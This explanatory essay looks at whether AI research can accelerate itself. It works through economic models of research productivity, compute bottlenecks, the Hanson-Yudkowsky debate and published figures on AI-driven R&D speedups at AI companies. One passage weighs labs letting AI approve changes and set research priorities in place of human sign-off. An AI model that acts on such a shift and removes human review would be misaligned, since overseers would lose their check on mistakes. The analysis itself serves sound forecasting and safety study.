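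Suppose a factory's output is the potential of its method multiplied by the staff's skill at using it. The old method has a potential of 10 and the staff are at 90% skill, so it yields 9. A new method has a potential of 15, but the staff would start at 40% skill, so it would yield only 6 at first. They keep the old method, get slightly better at it, and have even less reason to switch the next year.

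In this feedback loop, each gain makes the next more likely, but the loop leads to a ceiling of 10 when 15 was available.

March also simulated how an organisation and its members learn from each other. The simulated world consisted of 30 statements, each true or false, that nobody could check directly. Fifty people started with random beliefs about them, and the organisation had an official view, which started blank. In every round, people adopted some of the official view, and the official view moved towards the beliefs of people who were right more often than it was.

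"Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning" (March, 1991) simulates an organisation and its members learning from each other. Everyone eventually agreed, though not always on the truth, and learning then stopped. Organisations ended up knowing more when their members were slow to adopt the official view. New members who conform quickly benefit individually, because the official view is usually more accurate than their own, but the organisation loses dissenters it could have learned from. The best results came when members conformed slowly and the organisation learned from them quickly.

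The model exaggerates the problem because nobody in it can check their beliefs directly against reality, while a real firm learns about some of its errors from its customers. Still, it gives a reason why better training and communication inside a firm can reduce what the firm eventually learns.

### Engelbart's attempt

Douglas Engelbart's group deliberately tried to get better at improving itself, which most organisations do only by accident. In 1962, at the Stanford Research Institute, Engelbart proposed using computers to "augment human intellect". By this he meant "a way of life" in which people use hunches alongside powerful concepts and electronic aids, rather than isolated clever tricks (quoted in Nielsen 2015). Under his strategy, which he called bootstrapping, the group would build tools for people who build tools, use them for its own work, and so get faster at making the next ones.

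In 1968, Engelbart demonstrated his group's work to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. They saw their first mouse, along with working hypertext, on-screen editing and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the group broke up. Several members went to Xerox's new research centre nearby, which developed some of the same ideas further.

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about what to learn from this. Robin Hanson, an economist, imagines a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools in secret, using each to improve the others, until it can dominate most industries. He considers Engelbart the person who came closest to trying this. Engelbart had the right invention, foresaw its uses decades ahead, and led a skilled team for years. Yet his tools don't seem to have made the team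 radically more productive, even at improving tools.

Hanson doubts that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped much. He thinks a tool becomes effective only through thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. He asks why anyone should expect a small team with an AI to do what UberTool couldn't.

Yudkowsky argues that Engelbart's tools, like the word processor, did not help with the hardest thinking. His group might have become 50% more productive, used that to gain another 10%, and then another 1%. Together these gains would make the group about 1.7 times as productive, which is too little to compete with an outside world that has a thousand times as many engineers. Yudkowsky thinks the outcome would have been different if the tool had itself been a mind that could take over more and more of those engineers'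 work.

Engelbart's plan arguably did work, but across a whole industry, so no single group could keep the gains to itself. Engineers now design every new chip on computers that run on the previous ones, and programmers share their improvements over a network of the kind he imagined. Hanson lists several reasons why leaders in general fail to get far ahead: competitors copy what they can see, shared standards make copying easier, and a winner's suppliers gain along with it.

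Both explanations of Engelbart's failure fit the facts, and they differ mainly in what they imply for AI. If his project failed because it lacked thousands of small improvements, AI agents like Weco's can now supply some of them. But many small insights about a tool come from people who use it in ways the designers never thought of, and a closed project would need another source of such insights. When Yudkowsky suggested adding "recursivity" to a list of things that let one competitor pull ahead, Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood it and didn't see why AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

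### Are firms already superhuman?

A broader version of Hanson's doubt starts with large firms, which already outperform any individual. An aircraft maker can design an airliner, which no single person could do, and it can work on a thousand problems at once, hire specialists in any subject and outlive its founders. Such a firm has good reasons to get better at improving itself, plenty of money to do so, and legal control over almost all of its structure. If superhuman ability were enough for runaway self-improvement, the argument goes, some firm should have achieved it by now.

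Firms are made of human minds and have all their limits. An aircraft maker is superhuman in breadth and endurance, but not in the speed or depth of a single line of thought. Its slow progress at improving itself is therefore much weaker evidence about a system that can also improve the minds it is made of.

I think the reply succeeds against the strong version of the argument, but not all of a firm's slowness comes from its members' brains. Yudkowsky repeats a well-known story about the shutdown menu in Microsoft's Windows Vista. Forty-three people had a say in it, the discussion lasted more than a year, and the result was a couple of hundred lines of code that impressed nobody. Any one of them could presumably have written it in a week, so cleverer colleagues might not have helped.

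Hanson also has more specific reasons to doubt that one small team's AI could outgrow the rest of the world. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces fifteen of them in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Several concern research as an institution. Hanson claims that most economic progress doesn't come from basic research, that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses, and that intelligence is not vastly more useful for research than for other work. If he is right, adding brilliant minds to a laboratory helps less than one might hope.

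Some of the other items look weaker now. Hanson wrote that new designs for AI systems were becoming rarer and that high-level design had mattered only modestly. A year later, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which nearly all of today's large language models use. Muehlhauser also agreed with a reader's complaint that Hanson's citations support his claims less strongly than the wording suggests.

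### The AI laboratory as an institution

An AI company is also a firm, so it may still face some of these obstacles even when AI does much of its work.

AI agents largely avoid the problem of poor inheritance, because a computer can copy their files exactly. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine had the variation, selection and faithful copying that Yudkowsky says companies lack.

But replacing a company's AI model can have an effect similar to the new plant manager's, because routines that suited the old model may stop helping. When the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold for Polyglot was moved to a different model, it lost almost all its advantage.

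In March's simulation, an organisation stops learning too early when its recruits conform immediately. A company that sends every new lesson to all its agents at once may have the same problem. It can avoid this by letting some agents work without the shared notes, though this will look wasteful in the short run.

Approval delays are likely to matter more as work speeds up. Suppose a change to the training pipeline takes eight days of work and then waits two days for a manager to sign it off. If AI does the work 20 times as fast, the change takes 2.4 days instead of 10, and the wait grows from a fifth of the total to more than four-fifths. Even an infinitely fast AI would save only about ten more hours. The directors of the Indian mills ran short of time when they had two or three plants to oversee, and managers at an AI company may have to make decisions for thousands of agents.

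The company's leaders can shorten the queue by letting an AI approve routine changes, but accountability is harder to hand over. If a model gives a bank's customers bad advice, regulators and courts will want to know which person or company is responsible, and the bank will want the model to behave next month as it did last month. Hannan and Freeman described this pressure for reliability. It comes from outside the company, so automating the staff can't remove it. The company can partly get around it by selling a stable version of its model while experimenting on another internally, which a bakery with only one oven can't easily do.

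The incentives that work against improvement would also remain after automation. An AI company has a limited number of chips, and those it uses to serve customers this month aren't available for a risky experiment that might prove useful in two years. Sales figures arrive sooner than the experiment's results and are easier to interpret, and March expects organisations to neglect exploration under these conditions. AI agents don't have careers to protect, but the people who set their goals do. When two projects compete for chips, each manager can have a hundred agents write the case for their own project. The decision stays political as long as the people making it have something to lose.

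These obstacles would mostly slow an AI company's improvement loop rather than stop it, and much of the delay is voluntary. Anthropic, for example, imposed its experimental 14-day wait on itself. A competitor that lets its AI approve changes, allocate chips and set research priorities would complete each cycle faster, which would give other companies a reason to copy it. The advantage might be large enough for rivals to notice, unlike the advantage of better weaving practices in Mumbai. But human sign-off also catches mistakes, and a company that gives it up has to rely on its automated evaluators to catch them.

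## Why new ideas get harder to find

Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Even a laboratory without slow approvals, forgotten lessons or staff turnover would usually find its hundredth improvement harder than its first, because earlier work would have used up the easy ones. This limit comes from the problems themselves, so AI systems that do research face it too. But AI might increase the amount of research fast enough to make up for it.

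### Measuring research productivity

The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which compares how fast several technologies improved with how much research went into them. (Nicholas Bloom also worked on the experiment in the Indian mills. Jones is the economist Charles Jones, not the Benjamin Jones who studied the burden of knowledge.) The paper defines research productivity as

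yearly percentage improvement ÷ effective number of researchers

If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2% a year, and it later takes 400 to do the same, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was. To get the effective number of researchers, the economists usually divide research spending by the average earnings of men with a college degree. This also adjusts for talent, because less able researchers tend to earn less and so add less to the total.

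Computer chips are the clearest case. Under the pattern called Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, or roughly 35% growth a year. That rate stayed steady while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. The version of the paper published in 2020 gives the same figure.

| What researchers were improving | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
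|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18× | 18× |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23× | 52× |
| Corn yields (including crop protection) | 1969–2009 | 5.3× | 12× |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9× | 5× |
| Survival from cancer (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | 14× | 4.8× |
| Survival from heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24× | 25× |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23× | 41× |

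Estimates of how far research productivity has fallen depend a lot on which research counts. For chips, they range from 8-fold to about 350-fold. The highest estimates count only Intel's research, or only Intel's and AMD's. For cotton, productivity fell almost fourfold if only seed research counts, but rose if crop protection research counts too. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s, so ideas can get easier to find for a while.

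The figure for the whole economy also fell, even though it includes the gains from new fields. New fields might in principle make up for exhausted ones, as electricity followed steam and semiconductors followed electricity, but this decline suggests they did not.

### Harder by what measure?

These results depend on treating an idea as a percentage improvement. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions that benchmark. Bloom and colleagues themselves say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

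For chips, it matters a great deal whether progress is measured in percentages or in transistors added. Doubling a chip with 3,500 transistors, as in 1972, adds 3,500, while doubling one with 57 billion adds 57 billion. Measured in transistors added per researcher, research productivity has soared. But the use of percentages can't explain all of the measured decline in research productivity, because the medical figures count drugs approved and years of life saved, and most of those fell too.

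For self-improvement, the percentage measure is the more useful one, because self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much research each further percentage point takes.

Research may also have become less productive for reasons other than a scarcity of good ideas. For example, established firms may now spend more of their research budgets on defending their market position.

### Jones's equation

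In 1995, Charles Jones proposed an equation for how a stock of ideas grows:

growth in ideas = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- **A** is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make people or machines. The left side is the amount added to A each year.
- **L** is the number of researchers.
- **δ** (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- **λ** (lambda) is the crowding exponent from the discussion of coordination costs, which is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way.
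- **β** (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find as A grows.

Dividing both sides by A gives A's percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep A growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is above zero, the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can produce falls as A rises.

If β is 0.5 and a team of fixed size starts with growth of 10% a year, growth falls to 5% after 20 years, when A has quadrupled, and to 2.5% after 60 years, when A has reached 16 times its starting level. Progress never stops, but a hundredfold improvement takes 180 years, compared with 46 years at a steady 10%, compounded continuously.

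Bloom and colleagues estimate β for each field, assuming λ is 1. β is about 0.2 for chips, 3.4 for the US economy and 4.5 to 7.2 for corn. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip therefore makes the next percentage gain about 15% harder (2^0.2), while doubling the productivity of the economy makes it more than ten times as hard (2^3.4).

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though β is much lower for chips. It fell faster because chips went through many more doublings.

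### Why people couldn't multiply researchers this way

Steady growth in A requires more and more researchers if β is above zero. Jones suggested that ideas had helped increase the number of researchers, because better technology supports a larger population. This feedback loop is very slow. The world's population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, a rate that doubles it about every 57 years, and raising and educating a new researcher takes more than two decades.

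The loop also weakened as people had fewer children. *Against the singularity hypothesis* describes a 1960 model in which continued hyperbolic growth would have made the population infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

A country can also move people and money into research from other work. American research effort doubled about every 16 years from the 1930s, while the population grew only about two and a half times over the whole period. But a country can't keep doing this once most of its workers are researchers.

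AI researchers need no childhood. If a better algorithm lets the same model run on half the computing power, a company can run twice as many copies on the chips it already has. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* writes this as L = C × A, where C is the computing power available for research and A is now the efficiency of the AI software. Putting C × A in place of L in Jones's equation gives

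growth in ideas = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β) if computing power is fixed. Each doubling of efficiency makes the next percentage gain harder by a factor of 2^β, but the extra AI researchers multiply research output by 2^λ. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, slows down if it is smaller, and stays exponential if they are equal.

The table compares a fixed human team with AI researchers running on a fixed supply of chips. In every case λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

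| Researchers | β | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human team | 0.4 | 3 years | 12 years | 47 years |
| AI | 0.4 | 7 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| Fixed human team | 0.8 | 9 years | 147 years | 344 years |
| AI | 0.8 | 21 months | 42 months | 20 years |

AI progress speeds up when β is 0.4 and slows down when β is 0.8. Even at 0.8, AI achieves in 20 years what would take the human team more than three centuries, so progress can be fast without self-sustaining acceleration.

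The equation simplifies by assuming that AI does all the research and needs only computing power to do it, and by ignoring the time each round takes. It also assumes that a gain in efficiency always lets a company run proportionally more AI researchers, but a way to train a model with less computing power doesn't always reduce the computing power needed to run it.

Ord notes that the equation describes an explosion in AI labour, not in intelligence. Developers could also use their research to make each AI smarter, and would presumably choose whichever mix worked best, so he sees the model as something of a lower bound.

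### Estimates for software and AI research

Acceleration depends on the ratio λ/β, which economists call the return to research. When research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, this ratio equals technology's growth rate divided by that of research effort. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a return of about 0.2 for corn, 0.3 for the US economy and 5 for chips.

The return to research effort is harder to estimate for software. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) discusses the chess program Stockfish, which volunteers have improved for years. Research effort could mean the people working on the leading chess programs, or everyone in the world working on game-playing programs. If the program's efficiency grows by 30% a year, the first group by 40% and the second by 15%, the return is 0.75 with the first group and 2 with the second, so the choice of group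 alone determines whether it is above 1.

Progress can also be uneven. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network, and such a jump can distort estimates that assume smooth progress. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Research obviously does have an effect, so the data must be too poor to measure it.

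According to Cunningham and colleagues, that survey and a 2025 study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson both find that past software progress wouldn't have accelerated if research effort had stayed fixed. In Jones's terms, β is above zero for software too, so any acceleration would have to come from the extra labour that AI supplies.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the return to AI research at about 1. They take algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips all to be roughly tripling each year, so dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives about 1. But the estimates of algorithmic progress that they collect vary widely. The second column below shows the return each one implies if research effort triples every year.

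| Estimated yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied return to research |
|---|---|
| 1.5× (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5× (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3× (pretraining) | 1.0 |
| 3.5× (all of training) | 1.1 |
| 10× (all of training) | 2.1 |

Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now, which would lower all of these returns. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

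If AI did all the research, a return of 1 would be just enough to keep progress at a steady pace. Today AI does only part of it. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By their rough estimate, each point makes research 9% more productive, so a doubling makes it about 50% more productive. But with a return of 1, achieving the next doubling at the same pace takes twice as much research effort, so progress slows unless people add more staff or chips.

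With the tenfold estimate, the next doubling would need only about 40% more effort, and the loop would already sustain itself. But the 9% is probably too high, because it relies on engineers' own reports. On this evidence, AI research is close enough to the point where the loop sustains itself that ordinary measurement errors could put it on either side.

### Thorstad's argument

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses falling research productivity to argue against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The first fish caught are those that live in shallow water and bite easily, and the remaining ones are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

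Thorstad accepts that AI would be better than people at mastering large amounts of knowledge, which removes one cause of the decline. But he calls the underlying difficulty "a feature of problems, not agents", so even a more capable researcher would have fewer easy ideas left to find. Even a small decline compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. If each round makes the next one 5% harder, the hundredth is about 125 times as hard as the first.

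The growing difficulty of finding new ideas matters because the hypothesis Thorstad criticises requires growth to continue until AI is several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person but designed something far more important. Thorstad replies that one example from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, can't show that high returns will last.

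He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. But this argument depends heavily on the units. On the rating scale used in chess, each 400-point increase multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

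The most direct reply to Thorstad is that research effort can grow faster than the difficulty. A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post about the paper, makes this point, arguing that progress can accelerate even if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last. In Jones's equation, this happens when λ is greater than β. The commenter adds that AI wouldn't need to be vastly smarter than people to transform research, because vastly more AI labour could have much the same effect.

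Moore's law, one of Thorstad's main examples, turns out to support this reply. In Solomonoff's model, where faster computers speed up research on computers, the endless series of doublings takes four years if ideas don't get harder to find. With β at 0.2, the first doubling still takes two years, the second takes 1.15 instead of 1, and the whole series takes 4.7 years instead of 4. An 18-fold fall in research productivity sounds like a serious obstacle, but in this model it causes a delay of eight months. (Chip factories would cause much longer delays, but for a different reason.)

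With the economy's β of 3.4, the second doubling would instead take more than ten years, and the third more than 50.

So falling research productivity doesn't by itself rule out acceleration, and Thorstad's argument is strongest as a point about how long acceleration could last. For acceleration to continue, the return to research has to stay above 1 through every further doubling, and nobody has data on whether future AI research will meet that condition. Cunningham and colleagues list early diminishing returns among the best evidence against acceleration, because AI agents optimising algorithms on their own may soon run out of improvements they can find.

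### What AI's results in mathematics add

In 2026, AI systems solved many mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades. Most of the easy results in mathematics had seemed to be taken already, so these solutions complicate Thorstad's claim that difficulty depends only on the problem. It also depends partly on who is trying to solve the problem. A system that can check thousands of possible proofs and has read work from every branch of mathematics may find some old problems fairly easy.

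But these results don't measure β. In Jones's equation, a sudden increase in the number or skill of researchers produces a burst of discoveries whatever the value of β, and later discoveries can still get harder to find. Estimating the return to research requires knowing how much computing power each result took and whether equally hard results are taking more or less computing power over time, which lists of solved problems don't show.

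Mathematics may also suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof. Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid progress to come first in fields like this, including much of programming and algorithm optimisation. Success in mathematics is therefore a somewhat encouraging sign for the parts of AI research where tests are quick and clear. It is weaker evidence about AI's ability to choose research directions, because it may take months to learn whether a choice was good.

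Most theorems also don't make AI better at proving the next one. One exception is AlphaEvolve's search for faster ways to multiply tables of numbers, because neural networks perform that calculation constantly. A proof about prime numbers may be a much greater achievement, but it doesn't give the company that found it any more AI researchers.

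## How experiments, computing power and human judgement limit AI research

A company with thousands of AI researchers would soon have more ideas than it could test. Most tests need chips, and someone has to decide which ideas to test and which results to trust. If any of these inputs is scarce or slow, it limits the whole process, however much the others improve.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a calculation helps less than one might hope, because the rest takes as long as before. The same arithmetic applies to any process in which only some of the work gets faster. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

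1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If AI does 80% of the work in a research project ten times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast. However fast the AI becomes at its share, the project can't go more than 5 times as fast. A team of workers faces the same limit when a fifth of a job can't be divided among them.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Overall speedup if that share is 10 times as fast | If it takes no time at all |
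|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 5× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 100× |

Automating the first half of the work can at most double the speed, while going from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its work and speed up only modestly, then speed up sharply as it automated the last few tasks.

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, but researchers can change the mix. If code becomes very easy to produce, they write more of it and may need less of something else. How much this helps depends on how easily one kind of work can replace another.

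### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if it can't. A baker can use margarine instead of butter, but extra flour won't make up for a missing oven.

Research labour can replace some computing power. A careful researcher chooses experiments better, tries ideas on small models first, stops failing runs early and writes code that wastes less chip time. But if the only way to learn whether an idea works is to train a large model, additional researchers can't test their ideas without more chips.

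Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs a firm uses when their relative price changes by 1%. The table shows how much research output would rise if a company multiplied its research labour without adding computing power for experiments. It uses the standard formula and assumes that the two inputs start out equally important.

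| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | no limit |

If σ is below 1, output soon reaches a ceiling, even with unlimited AI labour. If σ is 1 or more, labour alone can keep raising output.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from AI companies' past choices. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If the price of computing power halves and companies respond by buying more than twice as much per researcher, the inputs look like substitutes. If companies buy less than twice as much, the inputs look like complements.

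Labour and chips looked like substitutes when Whitfill and Wu used the companies' total research computing power, but like strong complements when they allowed for the growing size of the best models. Suppose a company gets ten times as many chips while its newest model takes ten times as much computing power to train. It can run ten times as many small experiments, but no more experiments at full scale. Which measure matters depends on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models, and the spending data don't show that. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

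A better test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive, and suggest AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. Companies could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both, which would be cheaper still.

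Experiments already take up most of the computing power that companies use for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for work that never directly affected a public product's weights.

### Algorithms that need scale

Computing power could also limit progress by restricting the size of the final training run, even if experiments needed none. Some algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. If most are like that, a company that stops enlarging its training runs will stop benefiting from better algorithms.

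Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. In the usual model, capability is A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing power used for training. In the extreme model, capability is T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. If both start at 10, capability is 100 in both models. A tenfold improvement in algorithms raises it to 1,000 in the usual model but leaves it at 100 in the extreme one, because the company doesn't have enough chips to benefit from it.

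Past progress fits the idea that algorithms need scale, but it may also reflect what companies chose to look for. They expected to have more chips each year, which gave them a strong reason to seek algorithms that suited large models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might find more algorithms that don't need scale.

Companies can also overcome a shortage of chips by raising money to buy more. Better models bring in more revenue and attract investors, and the chips bought with that money help produce better models. But this loop depends on factories, power stations and planning permission. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

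### Slow instruments as delayed neutrons

In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, slow instruments could slow AI's self-improvement as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's pile. If quick software changes alone gave a k below 1, and only discoveries that depended on slow experiments raised it above 1, those experiments would determine how fast AI improved.

The table gives an invented example in which k is always 1.05. Software changes take one day per round and experiments take 90 days.

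| k from one-day changes alone | Added by 90-day experiments | Time for the gains to double in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0 | 14 days |
| 1.01 | 0.04 | 39 days |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 169 days |

In the last row, the slow experiments produce only a seventh of the gains, but they make growth 12 times slower. The middle row shows how easily this limit can disappear. Once the quick changes can sustain themselves, the process no longer has to wait for the slow ones.

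Yudkowsky doubts that slow instruments would hold back a very capable AI for long. An AI can look for ways around the delay, such as simulating an experiment or choosing problems that don't need one. It might also learn more from each observation than people do. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he imagines a superintelligence that is considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. An AI could also build faster instruments. In another 2008 essay, he points out that laboratories already made DNA to order, some within 72 hours.

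His first argument is the strongest for AI research, where most experiments are computer programs and a better algorithm can make the next experiment faster. His second argument has a limit that intelligence doesn't remove. If two theories make the same predictions for every observation so far, nobody can tell which is right without a new observation. An AI may have many plausible ideas about how a model ten times as large as any before it will behave, and still have to train one to find out.

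Outside computing, delays can be much harder to avoid. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, gives the example of a drug's effects over decades of use, which no amount of intelligence can reveal early. But a self-improvement loop in software doesn't depend on that information.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their own research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. As of May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

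These figures measure lines of code rather than progress. An AI may write 500 lines where a person would have written 100, and engineers use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, but no one would have spent that long on it. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

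In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and the wording of a survey can sway their answers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no".

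Tests with fixed goals are easier to interpret. With each new model, Anthropic asks Claude to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting program left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs won't become 52 times as fast. But it is fair to compare the models with each other and with the person, because they all had the same task.

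### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these figures directly measures how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside measurement. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

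The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024.

| How METR estimated the speedup | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× |
| 95% confidence interval of the main estimate | 1.5× to 2.8× |
| Range across other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1× to 2.9× |
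| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is lower when all developers are included, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

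All of this concerns tasks with clear instructions and answers. Anthropic's models also solve most of the problems in some of the company's benchmarks now, which makes further progress harder to measure.

The public can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.

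An earlier case shows how much such editing can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

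### How much of the speedup came from AI?

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors contributed a good deal in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computing power wasn't the cause, which Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

If AI did cause most of it, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps. (She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the removed evidence.)

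1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and larger training runs are the other. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Better algorithms need both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and σ is 1, output rises with the square root of labour. Doubling it takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9 times.
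3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today is 10 times.

This fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who estimate their own gain at about 12 times. But they may be overestimating it, and Cotra's answer depends heavily on assuming that σ is 1. If σ were 0.5, no amount of extra labour could more than double the pace of algorithmic improvement.

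Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of the pace of progress through extra labour rules out the strongest versions of the computing bottleneck, in which more labour barely helps. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of chips will slow progress later. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

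Davidson's argument assumes that the computing power for experiments didn't also start growing faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it probably did, because a company whose researchers suddenly get through more work has a strong reason to buy them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

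If software progress has become 2.5 times as fast and research computing power grew no faster than usual, AI must have multiplied research labour by about 5.3 in this model. If research computing power is now twice what the old trend would have given, a factor of 3 is enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

METR's finding about training doesn't settle the question, because a company can give its experiments more chips without enlarging its final training runs. Anthropic may have the data that would settle it, but hasn't made them public.

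Self-sustaining acceleration can't depend on a growing supply of chips. If each gain in AI labour requires more chips, self-improvement can go no faster than companies can buy them. Even on METR's reading, Anthropic's chip supply grew throughout, so a doubled pace doesn't show that AI could keep accelerating without adding more.

### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

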